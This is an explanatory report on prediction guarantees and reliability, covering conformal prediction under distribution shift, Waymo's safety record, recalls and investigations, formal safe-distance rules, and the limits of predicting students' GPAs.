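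Luo and colleagues tested the system on two collections of recorded drives, using about 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration. The share of missed dangers, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, stayed within the theoretical limit. On one collection, the system gave false alarms in well under 1% of safe situations.

They also applied the method to a robot arm that picks up objects. With the miss rate limited to 5%, the system failed to predict 5% of failed grasps and gave false alarms for 11% of successful ones. With a 10% limit, it missed 10% of failed grasps and gave false alarms for 4% of successful ones. When the researchers replaced the robot's forecasts with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system gave false alarms for 90% to 95% of successful grasps. A guaranteed miss rate is therefore no evidence that the underlying model is good, and a buyer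 should also ask for the false alarm rate.

The limit applies to each dangerous situation separately, so failures can still occur together. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may matter to a company with a large fleet. In their tests, the miss rate varied little from one split to the next. But they used only one trajectory from each recorded scene, so the tests could not show whether misses occur together.

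### Why successive moments on a road are not exchangeable

If a pedestrian walks behind a parked van for two seconds, a car recording ten frames a second may estimate her position poorly in twenty successive frames. Shuffling the frames of the whole drive would scatter those errors, a pattern that almost never occurs in a real recording. The order of the frames therefore affects how probable the recording is, so the frames are not exchangeable. A range calibrated on the clear stretch of road before the van can miss her true position in all twenty frames.

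Even if a guarantee holds at each moment, the chances of failure can add up along a path. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the chance of any failure by the sum of the chances at each moment. With 99% coverage at each of 20 moments, the guarantee for the whole path is only 80%. To guarantee 99% for the path with this bound, the car would need 99.95% coverage at each moment.

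A common solution is to treat a whole path as one case. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) assumes that recorded paths are exchangeable but lets the errors within a path depend on each other in any way. In the simplest version, an engineer finds the largest error in each of 99 recorded paths and uses the 90th smallest of these as the error bound. A new path then has at least a 90% chance of staying within that bound of its prediction at every moment.

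*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the clearance between a car and the road users around it. It calibrates on whole driving sessions and represents each by its worst moment, so a session with thousands of moments counts as only one case. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 sessions, and they must resemble the sessions in which people will use the car.

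Adaptive conformal inference needs no recorded paths, because it adjusts the range during the drive. Suppose the car widens its range by 9 centimeters after every miss and narrows it by 1 centimeter after every hit. If the range stays about the same size over a long drive, there must be about nine hits for each miss, or about 90% coverage, whatever order the errors come in. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses adaptive ranges of this general kind to plan a path among pedestrians.

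The adaptive approach does not guarantee coverage at any particular moment. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) points out that it guarantees coverage only in the long run, not at all moments at once. A pedestrian could be outside the car's predicted range for fourteen frames in a row on a drive with 90% coverage overall. The range also widens only after a miss, which may be too late to protect the pedestrian.

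### When new cases differ from old ones

A change in the population can also break exchangeability. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) measured the effect using new test sets for two well-known image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Other researchers had built these sets by following the original procedures, so the new pictures closely resembled the old ones. On CIFAR-10, prediction sets intended to have 95% coverage contained the right label for only 88% of the new pictures. On ImageNet, coverage fell from an intended 90% to 80%.

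Coverage can drop much more than this. *SteelAgent* (2026) tested 90% ranges for the strength of steel on data from a source not used to build the model. About 38% of the ranges contained the true strength, 52.4 percentage points below the target. A college that starts recruiting in a country with a different school system runs a similar risk.

Many published tests can't detect this problem. Cauchois and colleagues point out that splitting one data set at random makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable by construction. Luo and colleagues tested their warning system that way, so their results don't show how it would perform in a new city. A college could run a more demanding test by calibrating on one year's students and checking coverage on the next year's. *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026) sets out such a test for forecasts of university intake, calibrating on 2024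 and testing on 2025, after a change in regulations.

Reweighting can restore coverage when only the mix of cases changes. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes the method. Suppose applicants from rural schools become twice as common, but a rural applicant with a given file has the same prospects as before. The college then counts each rural student's error twice when it ranks the old errors. To do this, the college must know, or estimate well, how much more common each kind of applicant has become. Reweighting can't help with a kind of applicant who never appeared in the old data.

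Cauchois and colleagues protect against shifts whose direction nobody knows, as long as their size is limited. Let r be the factor by which a kind of case becomes more common. One way to measure the size of a shift is to average ½(r − 1)² over the old cases. If a range covers a share β of the old cases, then after any shift of size ρ or less it covers at least

β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)).

To keep 90% coverage, the college sets this expression equal to 0.90 and solves for β. Suppose it wants to allow for any shift up to the size of one that doubles a group from 5% to 10% of applicants. Then ρ is about 0.026 by this measure, and β is 0.95. The college therefore uses the 95th smallest of its 99 errors. The worst shift of this size doubles the share of students whose GPAs lie outside the range, from 5% to 10%.

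Raising the probability from 90% to 95% widens the range by an amount that depends on the tail of the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the range becomes about 19% wider, so ±0.70 becomes about ±0.83. For Model B, the 95th smallest error is either 0.1 or 2.1, depending on how many of the unlucky 5% are among the 99 students.

In Cauchois and colleagues' image experiments, the robust sets had better coverage than the standard ones and were not much larger. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) addresses the harder case in which the new data have no labels. The paper's method also reduced the loss of coverage on three image collections, but it produced larger prediction sets.

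The user has to choose the bound ρ, because no one can tell from calibration data how much the future will differ from the past. Cauchois and colleagues suggest searching the old data for sizable groups with unusually large errors and choosing a bound that gives those groups adequate coverage. They describe this as a heuristic and call the right level of robustness perhaps the most glaring open question in their work. In a test of one fixed bound on nine data sets, the wider ranges restored coverage on most, but not on some with larger shifts. A carmaker or college also has an incentive to choose a small bound, because the narrower ranges it produces make the model look more useful. An outside reviewer should therefore ask how the bound was chosen.

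A system can also cause a shift by acting on its own ranges. If a car leaves more room around pedestrians, some of them may step out sooner, and its past prediction errors no longer describe their behavior. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows how updating the safety margins of a group of interacting machines can invalidate the margins' guarantee, and adds a correction for the resulting shift.

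Users can watch for a loss of coverage once they know the outcomes, and *SteelAgent* suggests tracking recent coverage and investigating any shortfall. A car can check a forecast within seconds by observing where the pedestrian went, but a college may apply the same ranges to another year's applicants before it has the grades needed to check those ranges.

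## Self-driving cars: rare failures and how they are limited

Engineers can't verify a vision network on every possible street scene, and statistical guarantees still allow some misses. The safety of a self-driving car therefore depends on how often its networks fail on real roads and what the rest of the car does when they fail.

### Human drivers as the standard

Self-driving cars were still not in large-scale use in 2022, thirteen years after Google started its project. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance argued that this was because machine learning benchmarks measure a model's average performance, but a self-driving car has to match the worst-case performance of people.

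Vance's numbers were deliberately rough. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion. The best models for reading handwritten digits got about one in 1,000 wrong. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had reduced failures in a text generator to about one in 33,000. By this measure, drivers were about 300,000 times as reliable as the text generator. Vance expected AI to catch up eventually, but he expected each extra "nine" of reliability (from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example) to typically take about as much work as the one before.

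Some readers replied that labeling an image and avoiding a catastrophe are different tasks. With less than a second to look, people may be worse than networks at understanding a scene, but they stay safe by acting cautiously, for instance by slowing down when they don't understand something ahead. Another reader pointed out that a driver can later correct most wrong decisions.

Given these replies, fairly ordinary judgment could produce Vance's figure of one in 10 billion. If a driver misjudges one situation in 100, and someone dies only when the driver makes five independent misjudgments in a row, the chance of a death is 1 in 100⁵, or one in 10 billion. Real misjudgments are not independent, since a drunk driver is likely to get all five wrong. But a car may not need a nearly perfect detector if it can detect when its uncertainty is high and slow down in time.

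It is hard for a neural network to detect when it is unsure. If a car's network classifies an overturned truck as open road with high confidence, the car won't slow down. One reader suggested that a digit classifier could make almost no errors if it declined to answer on the most confusing 0.2% of images, but another objected that getting a network to say "I don't know" meaningfully was still cutting-edge research.

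Robotaxis have since come into large-scale use. Rivers reports that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles in November 2026. Assuming 100 decisions per mile, the company's driverless cars had made about 27 billion decisions by June 2026, with about three crashes that caused serious injury or death. That is about one such crash per 9 billion decisions, close to the standard Vance set for deaths alone. But this rate is for a whole system, with several kinds of sensor, remote human helpers and a limited choice of roads, so it is not evidence that any single network is that reliable.

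### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash data and its method for comparing them with human driving. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports that they had 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply about 58 such crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo. The rates for each city suggest that two of the three were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

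Waymo's researchers estimate the human crash rate from police crash records and total miles driven in the counties where Waymo's cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Because crash rates vary widely by location, they give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The estimated human rate of serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

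They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi company knows how far its own cars drove before each crash, so the fair human rate to compare with is one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Using one crash per 200 miles as the human rate would make a robotaxi that drives exactly like a person look twice as dangerous.

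Waymo counts any crash that involved contact with its car, regardless of who was at fault. It relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and if it can't get a report in time, it marks the severity as unknown. The total includes only about three serious crashes, so misclassifying a few would noticeably change the rate.

The figures for less serious crashes are based on more data. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than the human benchmark, a difference of 841 crashes. The benchmark includes a correction for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

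An overall reduction can hide differences between types of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. These made up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The data don't show how often the Waymo was the car in front.

The comparison has other gaps. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the available mileage data don't allow an adjustment for time of day. None of the cities gets much snow. The human crash rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Whether a robotaxi should have to beat the average driver or a good one is a separate question.

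Waymo staff developed the benchmark, but peer-reviewed journals have published the method and anyone can download the data to check the results. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised the company's openness and said it would support independent research, though this does not amount to endorsing the 95% figure. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The advantage therefore probably does not come mainly from Waymo's cars being newer or from quirks in police records.

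Three serious crashes is a small count, but it is far below the human benchmark of 58. By the usual formula for rare events, the fleet's underlying average over the same distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. That would be a reduction of 85% to 99%, if the human benchmark is right. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers on these streets is strong.

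### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries, so the same mileage reveals much less about them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. They took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths must drive

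3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse than the national one. For 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, that would take twelve and a half years.

A fleet as dangerous as the average American driver would average about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so zero deaths would be good news but only weak evidence that Waymo's cars are much safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles for a fleet with the national rate, enough for roughly 96 deaths.

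People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, though the known cases began with another driver or rider. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the others. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car struck him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's published comparison does not include Dallas, and its data end before this crash.

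Whether the calculation for a fleet with no deaths applies therefore depends on which deaths count. If every death in a crash involving a Waymo counts, and the two in 2025 were the only ones before July 2026, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the national figure of 1.09. Counting only deaths that Waymo's cars caused might give zero, but the human rate would then also have to exclude drivers who were not at fault. Neither count is directly comparable with the national figure, which is a rate of deaths across the whole country, including freeways, rather than a rate of vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

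Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. As indirect evidence, it cites simulations of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These tests use known kinds of crash, so they can't reveal a new kind that only a machine would cause.

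The mileage calculation also assumes that the death rate stays constant, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Most of the 271.3 million miles were driven by versions no longer in use. An update can remove a hazard or introduce one, and a new hazard may take months to noticeably change an average over all versions.

### School buses and a change to the software

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In fall 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

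In a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traced this to a software release dated August 20, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off. The feature and the new prediction method presumably each looked reasonable in isolation, and the fault appeared only when they operated together around a stopped school bus.

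The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first known incident was on September 22, and police issued twelve citations between September 25 and November 14. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It reported no collisions, so these failures would not have changed its crash record.

A large fleet with a good average safety record can still have the same kind of failure regularly. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a single incident in which a Waymo drove around a bus near children who had just got off. Waymo's cars had by then driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, so NHTSA judged it highly likely that there had been other such incidents.

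The problem continued after the November update. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car had stopped correctly, and the remote assistant made the mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, so the human standard here is not high.

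In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. The agency has not yet reached a finding. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March. That may reflect a real improvement, but it does not establish that no car has passed a stopped bus.

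### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, says the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. It was morning drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The child had minor injuries.

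Waymo said its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before impact. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) also reports the company's claim that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. That impact would have had more than five times the energy, because energy grows with the square of speed. The Robot Report notes that Waymo's claim is hard to verify because the company had not released a video.

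Even if the claim is right, it concerns how the car reacted once the child appeared. NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the time of day and the children on the street. Driving slightly slower could have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with each foot travelled. Braking from 17 to 6 miles an hour reduces that square by 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that began braking just as hard at the same place would have stopped in time from any speed up to √253, or 15.9 miles an hour. The reported speeds are too rough to establish what would have happened, but the calculation shows why people who slow down near a row of parked cars outside a school can react more slowly and still avoid a collision.

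Nobody has yet established the cause. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story from late November, mentions the NHTSA and NTSB investigations but no findings.

### Closed lanes, floods and police officers

Waymo's cars had failed in freeway construction zones before the failures of seven cars on May 18, 2026. In the Phoenix area, one car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone on April 11, and it happened five more times on April 19, according to The Washington Times (2026). In its June recall, Waymo said the software might fail to recognize the construction zone or might put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Better perception would not have prevented the second kind of failure, because the car could recognize the zone and still enter it.

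*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of NHTSA's recall summary, records that Waymo stopped freeway driving while it worked on a fix and resumed it on June 25. On November 9, three cars entered an active construction zone. The next day, another car briefly drove on the shoulder as it tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued another recall. As of late November, it was still working on a permanent fix.

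Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it excludes this freeway driving. A passenger could not have used the 95% figure to judge the risk of a freeway trip.

On the same day, Waymo filed a recall over intersections where a police officer directs traffic. Claims Journal reports that a car followed an officer's directions, something then blocked the officer from view, and the car had a collision. Waymo had finished the software update for that recall on November 6. The fault resembles that of a tracker that loses a pedestrian behind a van, but the car apparently needed to retain an instruction as well as a position.

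Flooded roads led to another recall in May 2026. On faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it further restricted the weather in which its cars drive and updated their maps. NHTSA recorded that every affected car had these interim changes by April 20.

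### Sensors, safe stops and a smaller operating domain

Since engineers can't make the networks perfect, they build safeguards around them. Extra sensors help when a camera misses an object, but the school-bus fault was in the car's decision-making. In its recall filing, Waymo noted that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional while its cars drove past the buses. Those sensors help protect a child who steps out, but the car has less time and distance to brake than if it had stayed where it was.

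A fallback is what the system does when it should not rely on its model. Waymo's cars are Level 4 on a common industry scale. According to the NTSB, a Level 4 system must manage its own failures and come to a safe stop without expecting a person to take over. A Waymo can also stop and ask a remote assistant for advice, as the car in Austin did.

Stopping is safest at low speed and when few cars do it at once. A car that stops in a freeway lane is a hazard for the cars behind it. Human help can also run short. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars reached dark traffic signals and requested human confirmation before crossing. Waymo said the surge of requests caused delays, and some cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. The usual estimate of how often a car needs help would not have predicted this, because one event caused hundreds of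 cars to need help at the same time.

The operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. Waymo immediately responded to both the floods and the closed lanes by restricting this domain. This works even if nobody understands the fault yet, because a car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a freeway construction zone. But it makes the service less useful, and the car or its operator has to know when conditions are no longer within the domain. A company can look up whether a street is a freeway, but a lane may flood, or a crew may close it, within minutes.

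### A distance that rules out rear-end collisions

Some safeguards come with a proof. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The simplest rule sets the minimum distance a car must keep from the one ahead.

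The rule assumes the worst behavior within stated limits. The car ahead, traveling at speed u, suddenly brakes as hard as B. The car behind, at speed v, takes a response time ρ to react and may accelerate by as much as a in the meantime. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. The safe distance is the amount by which the rear car's stopping distance exceeds the front car's:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

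or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 meters per second (about 34 miles an hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the possible acceleration is 3 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s².

During the response time, the rear car travels 7.5 + 0.375 = 7.9 meters and reaches 16.5 meters per second. It then needs 16.5²/8 = 34.0 meters to stop, for a total of 41.9 meters. The front car stops in 15²/16 = 14.1 meters. The difference is 27.8 meters, so a gap of about 28 meters is enough. The rear car is faster than the front car until it stops, so the gap is smallest at the end and the cars can't have touched earlier.

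A rear car that starts this response whenever the gap shrinks to the safe distance will never hit the car ahead, as long as both cars stay within the assumed limits. The proof covers every possible sequence of braking and accelerating within those limits. It does not depend on how the car's planner works, because a simple program can check the distance and override the planner.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

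| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 28 m |
| Rear car also brakes at 8 m/s² | 11 m |
| Front car hits something and stops dead | 42 m |
| Response time is 1.5 s instead of 0.5 s | 59 m |

A company that assumes that its cars can brake hard can let them follow other cars much more closely, but the safety guarantee then fails on a wet road. If it assumes that any car ahead might stop instantly, its cars have to leave gaps that other drivers will keep filling. The rules aim to ensure that the car never causes a collision, but they can't prevent others from hitting it, such as a motorcyclist who runs into it while it waits at a red light.

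### When perception misses the car ahead

The formula uses the software's estimates of the gap and speeds. If the perception system misses the car ahead, the software treats the lane as empty and the rule sets no limit, so the car can crash even when the planner follows the rule.

A short lapse in tracking has the same effect as a longer response time. Suppose the car keeps a gap of 28 meters and its tracker loses the car ahead for one second, just as that car brakes hard. The total response time becomes 1.5 seconds, which requires a gap of 59 meters, so in the worst case the cars collide. An engineer can allow for one-second lapses by making the car always keep a gap of 59 meters, but no gap is long enough if the car never detects a stopped truck.

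Sayan Mitra's research group at the University of Illinois deals with this by separating the proof into two parts, one about perception and one about everything else. The group links them with what it calls a perception contract, which limits how far the perception system's estimates may be from the truth in each situation. The researchers then prove that the car is safe whenever the estimates stay within those limits, and test how often the real system's estimates do.

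For the two cars above, a contract might require that the estimated gap is never more than 2 meters too long, and that the estimated speed of the car ahead is never more than 1 meter per second too high. If the software estimates that speed at 15 meters per second, the true speed could be as low as 14, which raises the safe distance from 27.8 to 29.7 meters. Adding 2 meters for the error in the gap gives 31.7 meters. A car that keeps an estimated gap of 32 meters is therefore safe whenever its perception meets the contract.

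In *Verifying Controllers With Vision-Based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues built such contracts from data and the safety requirement. They applied the method to a lane-following vehicle and a farm robot that follows crop rows. Software tools could then verify the rest of each system. A looser contract is easier for the perception system to meet but makes safety harder to prove, so the researchers had to balance the two aims. Lighting, road surface and type of plant affected how often the real system stayed within the contract.

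They say that no available method can prove that the real perception system always meets such a contract. Instead, they measure the share of test images on which it does, which has the same limits as any test. The method makes testing much more useful, because engineers know exactly which errors can lead to a crash and can ignore the rest. A missed car is the clearest breach of the contract, because it can't be described as a finite error in the estimated gap.

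### What standards and rules require

A company that wants to put driverless cars on the road has to combine these pieces of evidence, usually in a safety case. This is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and lists the hazards and other topics that the argument has to address. Developers also have to choose indicators to track after launch, so they can tell when one of their assumptions is false. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe any particular test.

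Other standards cover parts of the argument. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system doesn't perform well enough, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian in glare. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies safety engineering to the AI components of road vehicles, including the data used to train them.

Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether a software release is ready, aiming for an "absence of unreasonable risk." It describes its crash statistics as a later check on that decision, not as proof that the cars are safe enough, which seems the right way to use them. But the school-bus fault of August 2025 got through the company's release process, and so did the June 2026 software that was meant to keep cars out of construction zones.

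The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles come closest to setting a numerical safety standard. Manufacturers must set their own acceptance criteria, but the rules suggest an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death per 250 million miles. Demonstrating that rate through driving alone would take about 750 million miles without a death, so manufacturers must also use simulation, track tests and audits. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is more demanding than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark and closer to what NHTSA is asking about the car in Santa Monica.

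In the United States, NHTSA acts mainly after something has gone wrong. It can investigate a suspected defect, and a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it and provide a remedy. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, which is how California could take Waymo off its freeways within days. NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and Waymo's comparison uses data from those reports. Under this rule, companies don't have to report a car that passes a stopped school bus without crashing. In Austin, the school district reported the incidents, and its buses carry cameras that film drivers who fail to stop.

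## College admissions: predicting a student's GPA

A college can compute what its GPA model will predict for any application, but it can't foresee whether the student will later fall ill, switch majors or find a good study group. The guarantees it can give about the model's errors therefore depend on how predictable grades are.

### How well 160 teams predicted grades

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, one of the most thorough tests of grade prediction. The challenge used data from a long-running study of US children born in large cities around 2000. For each of 4,242 families, the organizers gave researchers 12,942 variables from surveys, home visits and tests, collected between the child's birth and age nine. For half of the families, they also revealed the child's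 GPA at age 15, on a scale from 1.0 to 4.0. The researchers had to predict the GPAs of the other children.

The organizers scored each entry by a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from predicting the average for everyone).

The best of the 160 teams reached an R² of 0.19, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average GPA for every student.

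An R² of 0.19 is a small improvement over predicting the average GPA for every child. Suppose GPAs have a standard deviation of 0.7 and errors follow a bell curve. Predicting the average would then be within 1.37 points of the truth 95% of the time. An R² of 0.19 multiplies the typical error by √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9, which narrows the 95% range from ±1.37 to ±1.23.

Elaborate methods hardly improved predictions of GPA. The team that won for GPA combined penalized linear regression with two kinds of decision-tree model. In *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge*, Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues (2018) report that the team's predictions were at most 20% better than the average for any outcome. A regression on four variables did only slightly worse than the best entry. Three described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was recorded when the child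 was nine. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than the best of them were to the true values.

All the teams predicted many children well and the same few badly. The hardest children to predict tended to have unusually high or low GPAs, as expected when R² is low. If a model's predictions are right on average, an R² of 0.19 means that they are typically only 19% of the way from the overall average to a student's actual GPA. A student who will earn 1.5 points less than average typically gets a prediction about 0.3 below average, which is 1.2 too high.

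### Why similar children earned different grades

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, investigated where the remaining error came from. They divided it into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor makes, because the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. If two children with identical records earn GPAs of 2.4 and 3.8, the best single prediction for them is 3.1, which is off by 0.7 for each child. Learning error is the gap between a model's prediction and that best prediction.

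*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), an earlier version of the study, explains that adding records of more children reduces learning error but doesn't change irreducible error. Adding more variables about each child reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the model has more combinations to learn about. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no answers, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

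To find out what the models had missed, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. The main interviewer didn't know the children's predicted or actual GPAs.

| Child (not their real name) | Predicted GPA | Actual GPA | What the family described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | Took online classes in the basement that term and often played video games |
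| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | Had steady help from grandparents, an aunt and an elderly neighbor |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Had a frightening and sometimes violent relationship with her mother |

These cases illustrate three sources of irreducible error. Charles moved to the basement after the researchers had collected their variables, so no survey at age nine could have recorded the move. The researchers could have measured Lola's network of relatives and neighbors, but didn't. They did ask Hennessey how close she felt to her mother, and she chose the lowest of four answers, but a child whose mother was merely distant could have given the same answer.

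The researchers heard these explanations after the fact, and some children with similar troubles may have kept their grades up. The interviews also did not yield a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better.

Many other outcomes are even harder to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models and selected one. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For the typical outcome, the selected model's R² was only 0.01 higher than that of a regression on a single variable.

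These results come from about 2,100 families in one survey. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and note that newer models, pretrained on many other data sets, might do better. They also found that measures combining several answers were more predictable than other measures, with a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02, probably because random variation partly cancels out. A GPA averages many grades, so it should likewise be easier to predict than a grade in one course.

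### Predicting college grades from school grades and tests

A college has an easier task than the Challenge teams had, because it predicts grades about a year ahead instead of six years and has the applicant's earlier grades. The survey recorded no GPA at age nine. Lundberg and colleagues suggested that prediction may work better when the time gap is very short or when there is an earlier measurement of the same outcome.

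*Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) covers 14,620 students at several of the most selective US colleges. Their first-year GPAs averaged about 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.47. The 95% ranges below again assume that errors follow a bell curve.

| Information about the student | R² | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
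| None | 0 | ±0.92 |
| High-school GPA | 0.05 | ±0.90 |
| SAT or ACT score | 0.19 | ±0.83 |
| Both | 0.19 | ±0.83 |
| Both, plus background and other admissions data | 0.23 | ±0.81 |

The best R² in the Challenge was also 0.19, but the college predictions are closer in grade points because the students' GPAs vary less. The colleges had already selected students with excellent records, which leaves little variation for those records to explain.

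The bell curve also describes the largest errors poorly. If a model predicts a 3.5, the student's actual GPA can be at most 0.5 higher but up to 3.5 lower. The worst errors for students at these colleges are therefore nearly all overestimates.

Friedman and colleagues also ran a version with a separate adjustment for each high school, and it had an R² of 0.62. A college should not expect to predict new students' GPAs that well, because much of the apparent accuracy could be memorization. For example, if a high school sent only one student, the adjustment fits that student's GPA perfectly.

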